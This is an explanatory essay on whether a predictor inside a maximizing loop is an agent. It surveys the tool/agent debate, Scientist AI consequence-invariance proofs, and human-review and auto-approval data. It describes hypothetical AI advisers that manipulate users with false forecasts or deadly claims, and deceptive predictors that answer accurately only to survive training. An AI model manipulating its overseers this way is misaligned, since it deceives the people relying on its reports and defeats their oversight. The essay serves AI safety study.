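# Is a conditional predictor inside a maximizing loop a goal-directed agent?

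## The parts of the system and a small example

A conditional predictor takes a stated action and returns a probability or an expected value for an outcome. For example, a user enters the closure of one lane of a bridge and gets back a forecast of the evening traffic. The predictor doesn't recommend actions or carry them out. Adding a few lines of ordinary code produces a system that chooses actions. The code runs the predictor on each available action, converts each forecast into a number, and selects the action with the highest number. Since the early 2010s, people who work on AI safety have argued about whether this combination, which has gone by various names, is a goal-directed agent, meaning roughly a system that chooses its outputs because of the outcomes they bring about.

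The question matters in practice because some researchers propose predictors as a safer kind of AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argued for a "Scientist AI", which explains observations and attaches probabilities to answers, as an alternative to agents that plan and act by themselves. Yoshua Bengio, the paper's lead author, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and the predictor will first be used to block actions by other AI systems when the estimated probability of harm is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the design as separating prediction from "outcome-seeking agency".

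In the 2025 paper, Bengio and his co-authors warn that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal and letting outside code execute the answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for the predictor alone and does not address the safety of agentic programs built on top of it. So a reader could accept all their claims about the predictor and still not know what to think of the predictor plus the loop.

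### Four parts and one rule

The combination, or composite system, has four parts. One is the predictor: write P(o | a) for the probability it assigns to outcome o if someone takes action a. Another is the score, a rule U(o) that turns an outcome into a single number for comparison; economists call it a utility function. The candidate set A contains the actions under comparison, whether people listed them or a program generated them. The maximizing loop is the program that queries the predictor for each action in A, applies the score, and selects an action by this rule:

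$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

For each candidate action, the system multiplies the score of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, then adds up the products. The total is the action's expected score, and the system chooses the action with the highest one. Argmax returns the option with the highest score. If three options score 3, 8 and 5, it returns the second option, not the number 8.

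The loop literally executes a rule that is much older than AI and that people take as advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives "choose the act with the highest expected utility" as the basic slogan of expected utility theory, an account of how people should decide when they are unsure what their acts will lead to.

"Given a" has to mean "if someone takes action a", not "on learning that someone took action a". A delivery firm that hires temporary drivers every December will have records in which temporary drivers and high parcel counts go together, largely because of Christmas. If the firm hires temporary drivers in March, a system that relies on that correlation will forecast a December-sized parcel volume. The loop needs a forecast of what the action would cause. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys over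 400 works on "world models", which are learned models of how an environment responds to actions. It sets a related condition for a model to be fit for planning: when the action changes, the forecast has to change with it, stably and in a meaningful direction. In its notation, the planner and the reward query the world model but are not part of it. Its example of a capable model with no planner inside is a weather emulator.

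### The delivery firm

Suppose a delivery firm has a predictor of this kind. The manager asks how many parcels the firm will deliver this week, and how many miles its vehicles will cover, under each of three actions. The predictor returns these expected values:

| Action | Parcels delivered | Vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Reroute the vans | 1,040 | 8,200 |
| Hire temporary drivers | 1,120 | 9,800 |

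If the score is the number of parcels, the loop compares 1,000, 1,040 and 1,120 and picks the temporary drivers. If the score is instead the negative of the number of miles, so that fewer miles score higher, the loop compares −9,000, −8,200 and −9,800 and picks rerouting. Both scores use the same six forecasts, so the predictor doesn't need to be retrained or queried again between the two runs.

A manager who cares about both parcels and miles could subtract a penalty for each mile from the parcel count. At a penalty of 0.02 parcels per mile, hiring scores 1,120 − 196 = 924 and rerouting scores 1,040 − 164 = 876, so hiring still wins. At 0.1 parcels per mile, rerouting wins by 220 to 140. The two actions tie at 0.05, where one parcel is worth 20 miles. "Change nothing" scores below rerouting at every such penalty, because rerouting delivers more parcels over fewer miles. The loop would return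 "change nothing" only under a different kind of score, such as one that penalized disruption, or if someone removed the better options from the list.

The choice depends on both the score and the forecasts. If a shortage of drivers cut the forecast for hiring to 1,010 parcels, for example, the parcel-counting loop would switch to rerouting. The score does not affect the predictor or its forecasts.

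Expected values are enough here only because the scores are simple multiples or sums of the quantities in the table. If the firm had promised a client at least 1,100 parcels and cared only about keeping that promise, the loop would have to compare the probability of reaching 1,100 under each action. An average of 1,120 does not determine that probability, so the ranking could be different.

This separation resembles David Hume's view, which Bostrom (2012) cites in *The Superintelligent Will*, that beliefs alone cannot motivate action and that some desire is also needed. In the composite, P roughly corresponds to the beliefs and U to the desire. Bostrom draws on Hume to support the claim that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on which final goals it can have. In the firm's case, a more accurate predictor would work equally well whether U was based on miles or parcels.

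Engineers do not always separate the parts so cleanly. *Predicting Consequences and Reinforcing Navigation Policies with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a robot navigation system with all four parts. It takes the current camera view and several possible action sequences, predicts the features of the view that would follow each, scores each prediction by its match with an image of the destination, and executes the best match. The paper also tests giving the predictor the destination image from the start, and reports that this works better for planning. The predictor's forecasts may then change when the goal changes. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) describes a system that uses the goal to choose the candidate set. It samples actions that are likely to help with the goal, and only then predicts their consequences and estimates their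 value. The paper calls this module a "Goal-directed Controller". The delivery firm's predictor is more clearly separate from the goal than either of these, which makes it useful for argument but may make prediction and choice seem a little easier to separate than they are.

### Oracles, tools and agents

If the firm's software prints the table and stops, it is an oracle, an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom judged in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. The definition restricts only the system's output, not the process that produces it. Armstrong and O'Rourke expected in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate their users through the content of their answers. One of the two designs they offered in response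 chooses its answer as if nobody would read it. Calling a predictor an oracle therefore does not show that it has no goals.

If the software runs the loop and prints "hire temporary drivers" with the figures beside it, it is what Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, calls a tool. Karnofsky sketched such a program in pseudocode in 2011 and set out the distinction between tools and agents in a 2012 critique, which the forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* quotes at length. A tool calculates which action would maximize some parameter and reports the calculation to a person, while an agent makes the same calculation and executes the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes, displays the best one, and leaves the driving to the user.

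By Karnofsky's test, the firm's software becomes an agent once it posts the job advertisements itself. Bengio and colleagues (2025) use the word more broadly. In their usage, agents observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals, and agency comes in degrees. Karnofsky's test depends on who carries out the action, while theirs also depends on what the action is for. A fair amount of disagreement over whether a given composite "is an agent" comes from this difference in usage.

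Arguments about danger often use the term instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different goals favour the same means, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. An agent built to count the grains of sand on a beach and an agent built to calculate digits of pi have unrelated final goals, but both get further if nobody switches them off. Bostrom argues that intelligent agents are likely to pursue such means across a wide range of goals and situations, so the thesis applies to the composite only to the extent that the composite behaves like an intelligent agent.

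### Three questions that people run together

Someone who asks "Is it an agent?" may want to know whether the predictor has goals, whether the composite behaves as if it had goals, or whether the composite is dangerous, and these questions can have different answers.

If the firm's predictor had a goal for the outcome, its forecasts would depend on what they caused. For example, the evidence might support a forecast of 1,030 parcels from hiring the drivers, but the predictor might return 1,120 because that figure gets them hired. The loop would also choose to hire them if the evidence did support 1,120, so one can't tell the two cases apart from its choice and has to compare the forecasts with the evidence or examine what the training rewarded. Bengio and colleagues rest their 2026 argument on this difference between forecasting the consequences of actions and issuing forecasts to influence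 events. A predictor can also describe goals without having any, as it must to forecast what the firm's competitors will do.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent with some guaranteed competence at goals that take many steps must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that an algorithm can recover this model from the agent's policy, the rule by which it acts. The theorem does not show that a system with an accurate model has goals, and it does not cover agents that optimize only immediate outcomes. Finding a good predictor inside a system is thus weak evidence of goals, since systems with or without goals can contain one.

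An observer can test whether the composite behaves as if it had goals by changing the forecasts. With the driver shortage, the forecast for hiring is 1,010 parcels, and the parcel-counting loop switches from hiring to rerouting, which has a forecast of 1,040. If roadworks then cut the rerouting forecast to 990, the loop switches back to hiring. However the forecasts change, it chooses the option with the highest forecast parcel count. That looks like pursuit of a goal, even if the predictor has no preference about parcels. Karnofsky objected, in discussing Google Maps, that one can fit a utility function to any set of actions, so finding a goal that fits the behaviour shows little. The objection has less force here because the score is a line in the program, not something fitted to the behaviour afterwards, and editing that line changes the behaviour predictably. Formal definitions of goal-directedness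 differ on how much more to require.

Whether a system is dangerous is a separate question from whether it is goal-directed. Bengio and colleagues hold that the loss-of-control risks they describe require three properties together: intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to the system. Removing any one of these, they argue, would deal with most categories of that risk. The firm's composite chooses by outcomes, but its knowledge is limited to vans and it has only three actions, the worst of which wastes some wages. If the firm adds a fourth action, "leave every van in the depot", and the predictor accurately forecasts 0 parcels and 0 miles, the mile-counting loop selects it and the firm delivers nothing that week. The predictor had no goals and made no error. The failure came from scoring actions by miles and including one that delivers no parcels.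 Harm can also occur without a loop. The same 2025 paper includes bioweapon design and election propaganda among the possible misuses of a Scientist AI, and in those cases a person supplies the goal and carries out the plan.

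## Reporting the best action or carrying it out

Much of the argument over whether such a composite is an agent goes back to a phone call on 10 May 2011 and six weeks of emails, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published. Karnofsky was assessing the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that worked on making superhuman AI safe. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped found Skype, thought the institute's work was valuable. Karnofsky was doubtful because if a computer could calculate what would follow from each possible action, its makers could simply have it report the results to a person.

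Karnofsky's first version of the idea was a conditional predictor with no score and no loop. It had two lines of code, one that ran a prediction function on some data and a hypothetical action, and one that printed the result. Tallinn replied that connecting a "trivial 'master' program" to it would be enough to create a powerful optimizer. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the predictor to find which packets of data to send over the internet to minimize the oxygen in the atmosphere. The goal of minimizing oxygen is entirely in the master program, so the predictor doesn't need to have that goal.

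Karnofsky agreed that the predictor would be "enormously dangerous", but he worried more about a human user seizing control of the world with it than about someone connecting it to a program with a bizarre goal. Tallinn accepted that risk and added that such a user might destroy the world by accident, through a bug in the master program or an ambiguous question. When Tallinn later asked whether adding the loop would be "rather trivial", Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely", since a program that can only send data might accomplish less than a well-funded, able-bodied human. They disagreed about what people would build and where the main danger lay.

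### The program, line by line

On 18 May Karnofsky sent a fuller program, which he called the "Google Maps AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with at least human ability across most intellectual tasks. With the names shortened, the program runs like this:

```
U = build_score(user_request)
for each a in A:
    outcome = predict(a, D)
    value = U(outcome)
    if value > best_value:
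        best_value = value
        best_action = a
report(best_action)
```

The first line turns the user's request into a score, and Karnofsky assumed that the program would interpret requests about as well as a person does. The lines from `for each` to `best_action = a` are the maximizing loop, which makes forecasts from a fixed body of data D and records the best action so far. The last line displays the best action, breaks it into smaller steps and shows forecasts for different times and conditions.

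Karnofsky's program forecasts a single outcome for each action, whereas the rule given earlier averages over many possible outcomes. This simplification doesn't affect the dispute.

Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function had to exceed what people and computers could already do, and he asked Tallinn which function worried him. Tallinn also chose the prediction function, and later called it "a rug" under which Karnofsky had swept all the potential problems. A function that can forecast a world full of people might do its own planning, and Tallinn asked what would stop it from seeking more computing power when it faced a very hard question. Karnofsky saw prediction as a calculation like any other, and pointed out that people can estimate the consequences of an action without taking it. The pseudocode can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't specify how the prediction function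 works.

Tallinn's master program supplied a goal, a search for the best action and a way to act. Oddly, in an email five days after Tallinn first described it, Karnofsky put the goal and the search into his own program, the Google Maps AGI. Turning that program into Tallinn's optimizer would then require changing one line from `report` to `execute`, and perhaps adding an instruction to repeat.

Karnofsky based his 2012 distinction between tools and agents on whether the software reports the best action or carries it out, after the same calculation. In the text quoted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he argued that programmers can choose either last step if they can separate it from the calculation, and that nearly all modern software allows this. He also saw no reason to expect the tool's summary to be deceptive, because the tool isn't instructed to maximize anything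 through it.

Some of Karnofsky's correspondents had objected that a tool would need to gather data, which is already a kind of action. He answered that a tool takes its data as fixed and can recommend collecting more. Others had said that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore the institute's safety theory. That is a fair point about the institute's value, but it doesn't rebut the prediction that people will build agents.

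### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, began his answer in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) with the maximizing loop. Google Maps doesn't check every route, because there are far too many. A standard method called A* search extends the most promising partial routes first, judging each by its travel time so far plus an estimate of the time remaining. Faster variants guarantee only that the result is within a known factor of the best route. The chosen route therefore depends on the search method as well as the score.

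This difficulty remains even with perfect forecasts. Anyone can work out exactly what a given series of turns does to a Rubik's Cube, but researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. Yudkowsky argued that a general planner's plan would depend partly on the user's goal and partly on which plans its search could easily generate. Karnofsky's `for each` line hides that second influence.

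Yudkowsky's other main criticism was of the last line. Suppose the program recommends a DNA sequence and says that the resulting protein cures cancer. If users ask why, the full answer may be a calculation that no human can verify. After a dozen answers they can't check, users may change the score to also require that the plan be understandable. The program then has to predict what users will think when they read its explanation, and choose among explanations partly on that basis.

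Yudkowsky used an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur to show what can go wrong. A patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that there is no cure and that death is near and certain, because it predicts that the patient will believe this and commit suicide, which would end the disease at no cost. The patient's belief makes the statement that death is near come true, so checking the report's accuracy would not catch the problem.

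In the comments, Karnofsky proposed a more careful design. The program would calculate the best policy and print it using a "fixed algorithm" with no utility function, and it would answer questions about the policy's effects the same way. It would contain no code for carrying out the policy. People would inspect the policy, adjust the program until the results looked safe, and then act on them by other means. They would automate more only after many successes.

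Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed procedure could explain a superhuman plan. Every action has countless effects, and a useful report has to leave most of them out, so the program needs some knowledge of what people value to decide which to include. For example, if one plan for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house destroys her music collection and another spares it, the report should mention the music. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps already makes its alien calculations understandable through a good interface. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was far too simple a precedent. He pointed to the winning entry in Netflix's film-recommendation contest, a blend of 107 algorithms whose suggestions could hardly be explained.

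Both seem to be right about different plans. A printed table adequately explains the delivery firm's three options, and printing it requires no model of the manager's psychology. A table would not adequately explain the protein. But Yudkowsky's reply tends to conflate choosing which effects to mention because people care about them with choosing them for their influence on the reader. A program that always listed the same twenty quantities, for instance, would sometimes omit something important, but it would not be choosing its omissions to influence the reader.

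### Choosing an action and choosing a report

The difference between Karnofsky's fixed printout and the disease example can be put in symbols. Write V(a) for the expected score of action a, as the loop calculates it. Karnofsky's program finds the action with the highest V(a) and then reports it by a fixed rule. A program that maximizes over reports compares possible reports r by what will happen after the user reads them:

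$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r} \; \sum_{a} P(a \mid r)\, V(a)$$

Here P(a | r) is the probability that the user takes action a after reading report r. The formula applies when the report matters only through the user's choice of action.

Suppose the delivery firm's manager dislikes temporary staff. If the manager turns down a recommendation, the firm changes nothing and delivers 1,000 parcels. A program that knew this about the manager might compare the following reports:

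| Report | Chance the manager follows it | Expected parcels |
|---|---|---|
| Hire drivers, with the true forecast of 1,120 | 30% | 1,036 |
| Reroute the vans, with the true forecast of 1,040 | 95% | 1,038 |
| Hire drivers, with a false forecast of 1,300 | 90% | 1,108 |

Karnofsky's program reports hiring with the true forecast, because hiring has the highest V(a) and the calculation ignores the manager's reluctance. The program that maximizes over reports chooses the false forecast. If restricted to true forecasts, it would recommend rerouting, because the manager is likely to agree. Both programs pass the test of leaving execution to a person, since each prints a recommendation and stops, but the second already acts on the manager through its report.

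In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) stated the general principle that advice optimized to produce a result will also be optimized to win acceptance, which favours manipulating the client. Advice optimized to produce a result on the condition that the client accepts it doesn't have this bias, because the value of an outcome given an action doesn't depend on how probable the action is (in the notation above, V(a) contains no P(a | r)).

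This removes one danger but leaves others. If the score counts only whether the disease ends and what the treatment costs, and the candidate actions include killing the patient, a program that maximizes over actions will openly recommend killing the patient. Drexler noted that protection against such options has to come from the quality of the options and their assessment. He also warned that competition can bring manipulation back. If customers prefer the adviser that sounds most persuasive, the market will select for persuasive reports even when no program was written to maximize over reports.

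### What the person who carries out the plan adds

A tool is supposed to be safer because a person decides whether to act on its recommendations, and how much safer depends on how that person decides. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them harmful. One user checks each recommendation carefully and rejects 18 of the harmful ones and, by mistake, 49 of the sound ones. A second user cannot evaluate them and rejects a tenth of each kind out of general unease. A third user follows every recommendation.

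| User | Harmful plans carried out | Sound plans carried out | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks each plan | 2 | 931 | 0.2% |
| Cannot evaluate the plans | 18 | 882 | 2% |
| Always follows | 20 | 980 | 2% |

The careful user adds a second score, which includes things the program's score left out. A careful manager would refuse to leave every van in the depot, even though that plan minimizes miles. The user who cannot evaluate the plans prevents a little harm, but only by carrying out fewer plans, good and bad alike. If the user always follows the plans, the tool is an agent that acts slowly through the user. A user with bad intentions may check every plan competently and carry out the harmful ones on purpose, which was Karnofsky's original worry.

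These figures assume that the recommendations stay the same however the user responds to them. A careful user's record on ordinary plans is a poor guide to how well they would check a program that maximizes over reports, because such a program selects the reports most likely to pass the check. Misleading a user who always follows recommendations gains the program nothing, since an honest recommendation is certain to lead to the best action. Deception becomes useful when the user might refuse. Careful review therefore works best when the program chooses actions without regard to whether anyone will approve them.

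Most evidence on real reviewers comes from software development, where AI coding agents ask the user for permission to run commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The company measured it for *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once a tester had seen 50 or more requests.

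The testers had no property at stake, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that it could drop the requests, so 13.6% is a rough figure and may be low for people who guard their own systems. Still, a check that misses most of the clearly dangerous commands is much closer to the second user than to the first. In Anthropic's usage data, customers approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work. They may reject a plan because it is unwelcome rather than harmful, but the gap suggests that people exercise far more judgment over a whole plan than over each of its many steps.

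### Pressure towards agents, and a case for bounded services

Karnofsky expected AGI to arrive as a tool because most software already worked that way, and he thought people would connect it to an acting program only when they were very confident that this was safe. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without human approval. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix automatically, but people notice these programs less than the ones that show them suggestions.

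Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, turned this into an economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. It relies on Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the algorithm can at most double the system's speed. If a program takes ten hours to produce a plan and a person takes one hour to check it, checking is 9% of the total. Once the program needs only six minutes, checking is 91%, and removing the person would save the most time.

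The person's contribution may shrink as well. In "advanced chess", where a human and a computer play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the human partners chose among moves that several programs suggested. According to Branwen, from about 2007 teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as a slip of the mouse. Chess has a fixed score and quick feedback, so human judgment may stay useful for longer in tasks where people disagree about what counts as success.

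Branwen also argued that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to collect, what to compute and how long to think. An agent can always imitate a tool by only answering, so with enough data to learn when acting helps, it should never do worse. But Branwen uses "action" broadly enough to include a neural network's choice of which part of an image to examine. A system could gain a good deal from such internal choices and still leave every decision about vans and drivers to the manager.

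Drexler accepted that there is pressure for speed but denied that it affects every decision. He expected people to hand tactical decisions to machines in missile defence and financial trading, where fast responses are an advantage. High-level strategy unfolds over years, so a few days of human deliberation make little difference. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so people could get most of the benefit without giving up control. He expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless somebody forced them out.

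His alternative to a general agent was a collection of bounded services. In an engineering design service, one component would talk with the client, another would turn the client's wishes into technical specifications, and a third would generate, simulate and score candidate designs. The third component is a maximizing loop, but its goal covers only a single design with limited materials, time and cost. No component has the task of improving itself or optimizing the state of the world. The people who oversee the work also contribute to it, since finding out what the client wants is part of the design process.

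Drexler also proposed that advisers offer several options when clients can't reduce their preferences to one number. For the delivery firm, such a service would drop "change nothing", because rerouting is better on both counts. It would then show rerouting and hiring side by side and let the manager decide how many miles a parcel is worth. Because the manager's judgment now supplies part of the score, changing the last line of Karnofsky's program would not be enough to turn the service into an agent. Someone would first have to add the missing part of the score to the software.

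### How the predictions look in 2026

Software development has moved quickly towards agents. The share of GitHub projects that show activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, according to Anthropic, and users of its Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that by September Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's own codebase. These agents are language models that generate commands, and few work by scoring every item on a list. Their spread therefore bears on whether people will let AI carry out its own choices, but is little help in deciding whether a maximizing loop is an agent.

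On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making automatic approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. A classifier, a second program that sorts actions into safe and risky, now checks each action in place of the user. In Anthropic's tests it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that paid testers had seen. Teams and enterprises that adopted the mode also made about 25% more code changes, though keener users may have been the first to switch. The new default is close to what Branwen predicted. Karnofsky had expected people to wait until they were very confident that the system was safe, but Anthropic's main standard was whether the classifier did at least as well as an average user clicking through the requests.

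People still supervise agents to some extent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reported in February 2026 that experienced users let Claude Code run for longer without approving each step, but also interrupt it more often when something looks wrong. Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Among organizations with autonomous agents, the share that allowed some changes to live software without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, according to surveys described in Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026). Some of that drop may be due to differences in who answered, but it is still evidence against a steady move towards full autonomy. It is also consistent with the argument in the Knight First Amendment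 Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, whatever its capability.

Drexler's prediction about strategic decisions is harder to test, but its subject became a public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that AI leaders had clashed over whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against giving up control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that he distinguished machines governing people from machines doing more of the work, analysis and decision-making that people do now. This is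 roughly Drexler's distinction between strategy and tactics. The leaders' statements fit Drexler's prediction, but they are weak evidence of what any of them would do if a rival gained an advantage by deferring to its AI.

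## What is claimed for the predictor alone and what survives the loop

Karnofsky and Tallinn never settled whether a very good prediction function might make plans of its own. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) dealt with that question by assumption in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which is about how people could safely use a language model if it really was a predictor of the world. They assumed that such a model is "myopic", meaning that it makes the best prediction it can for each question separately and never gives a worse answer now to make later questions easier. They did not think training guaranteed this, and their list of what a capable language model might be on the inside included a deceptive agent that predicts well only to survive training.

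The Scientist AI papers try to secure a similar property through the design of the training.

### The target of training

In 2026 Bengio and colleagues set the predictor's target as a Bayesian posterior. One starts with a very broad set of theories about how the world works, gives each a starting weight that favours short descriptions, and then reweights them by how well they explain a fixed body of data. In symbols, the right answer to "how probable is y, given x?" is

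$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

where P₀ is the starting distribution, called the prior, and Dₙ is the data, which contains n records. The answer averages over all the theories that remain plausible. If two theories explain the records equally well and only one of them predicts that an action will do harm, the posterior gives harm a probability somewhere in between and doesn't bet on either theory.

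Much of the data is text, and people sometimes write things that are false or meant to get them what they want. A separate process therefore labels each record before training. For example, a record might state that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claimed in 2025 that the Earth accelerates upward, leaving the predictor to estimate whether the claim is true. The labels should keep the predictor from imitating the writers and picking up their goals. Bengio and colleagues list what the labeling process must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm for it.

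The posterior is called "honest" because its answers depend only on the prior, the range of theories and the data, not on the effects of giving an answer. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are thin. A trained predictor only approximates the posterior, so it can also be wrong because it has too little computing power.

An accurate predictor could still have a stake in events. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match to be right. The proposed remedy is consequence-invariant training, in which the loss measures only how far the answers are from the posterior. Nothing in the process may reward, penalize or select a predictor because of what its answers bring about once people use them, and this includes choosing among saved versions at the end of training. The predictor may still forecast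 consequences, including those of its own answers, when a question asks for them.

### A symmetry test for having no stake

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe a goal-directed system as one that breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess engine prefers winning to losing. A classifier also has a preference if it gives one class double weight for no reason in the data.

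The 2026 paper turns this idea into a definition. Let σ be a shuffle that exchanges possible futures, leaves the past alone, and preserves every prior probability. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such shuffle,

$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$$

Relabelling the futures in both the question and its context does not change the answer. A training process is invariant if relabelling both the predictor before an update and the predictor after it does not change the probability of that update.

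Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior is invariant. A predictor that assigns 50% to every question is also invariant, so invariance is not evidence of accuracy. A half-trained predictor will almost certainly not be invariant, because its errors are asymmetric. Bengio and colleagues therefore require invariance only of the training process and its loss. They argue informally that a loss that rewarded preferred futures would break the symmetry, and they leave the exact relation between the symmetry and the plain-language ban for future work.

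The main example is a random walk. A marker stands on a line of whole numbers and moves one step left or right at a time. If the published forecast gives a step to the right a probability between 25% and 75%, that becomes the step's actual probability. Publishing any forecast in that range makes it correct, so accuracy can't determine which one to publish. A predictor with a goal could use this freedom to move the marker to position 5.

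Let σ be the mirror that swaps left and right. Invariance requires the forecasts of a rightward step at any position and at its mirror image to sum to 100%. If the forecast is 70% at position 3, it must be 30% at −3. Walking the marker to 5 from every lower position would require forecasts above 50% at both 3 and −3, so no invariant predictor can do it.

The paper states two limits. The mirror leaves position 0 where it is, so an invariant predictor could still pull the marker towards 0 from both sides. The protection also depends on how many symmetries map a target to distinct alternatives that the predictor's language can describe, which the paper does not analyse. The second limit seems to me more serious for real events, because an ordinary week and a bankruptcy have different prior probabilities, so no permitted shuffle simply swaps them.

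 Bias between two such outcomes can therefore escape the test.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training never reaches the exact posterior, so the safety argument has to cover the imperfect predictors that it does produce. Bengio and colleagues first fix a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, after a filter has withheld those it rates as too risky, raises the log-odds of that event by more than a set amount compared with releasing nothing. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) They then sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. The theorem holds at every step of training:

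$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at random initialization. C_bad is an upper bound on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share within a band. Suppose that at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band at initialization, and that training multiplies that share by at most a thousand. Then at most one in a million is dangerous in any band after training. Every predictor belongs to some band, so the overall probability of a dangerous predictor is also at most one in a million. The proof is only this averaging step, and neither number comes from it.

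The case for a small R_shell is that the harms in question require many errors that fit together. In the paper's example, the predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and serious harm requires it to misjudge 100 crucial turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The authors call the 1% illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the example relies heavily on it. A network that never learned how slow manipulation works could misjudge all 10,000 turns for the same reason, and the share would then be much closer to 1%. The authors accept in the appendix that such predictors can be much less rare if harmful errors line up with changes that hardly affect the loss.

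For C_bad, the argument is that training has no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors and could favour them only by accident. That is plausible, but nobody can compute either factor directly in practice. A search could refute a small R_shell by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but finding none would not confirm it. The argument also assumes that the exact posterior would be safe behind the filter over a whole series of answers. That assumption could fail because many releases, each acceptable, could add up to an unacceptable risk.

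Besides agentic systems built on the predictor, Bengio and colleagues leave honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and groups of interacting predictors outside the guarantee.

### Whether a good predictor could become an agent anyway

Forecasting people well requires some representation of their goals and plans, and a hard forecast may require planning. Training might therefore produce a network containing an optimizer with its own goal, which answers accurately only as long as that serves the goal. Its answers to the training questions could look the same as an honest predictor's.

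Hubinger and colleagues replied that prediction is an unusually simple goal. A system trained to satisfy human preferences has to learn something very complicated, so training may more easily produce a simple ulterior goal plus a pretence of obedience. With prediction, most of the complexity lies in modelling the world, which a deceptive system would also have to do. They considered this the easiest version of the problem they knew of, but still unsolved. A predictor also has to represent which source of data it is predicting, and they worried that a drive for power might be a simpler way to get the same answers.

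In 2025 Bengio and colleagues added an argument from the prior. A theory with a hidden agenda takes longer to describe, and ten extra bits of description cut its prior weight by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But this penalty applies to theories within the posterior, and a hidden optimizer would be in the network that approximates the posterior. The 2026 paper deals with that case separately. To steer events, the optimizer must at some point give answers that differ from the posterior's, and if the differences are harmful enough, the predictor counts as dangerous and the bound applies to it. This reply is therefore only as strong as the case that C_bad and R_shell are small.

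### Neutral forecasts and a chosen action

Suppose the predictor works exactly as its designers hope, and a maximizing loop uses it to control the marker from the random walk. The loop can push the marker left or right, and a push works three times in four. The predictor forecasts these odds exactly, so its forecasts for the two pushes are mirror images. The score is the negative of the marker's distance from 5.

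At position 0, a push to the right gives an expected distance of 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 6 = 4.5, and a push to the left gives 5.5. The loop therefore pushes right, as it does from every position below 5, and it pushes left from every position above 5. An invariant predictor could not steer the marker this way through its forecasts, but the composite does it with forecasts that satisfy the symmetry.

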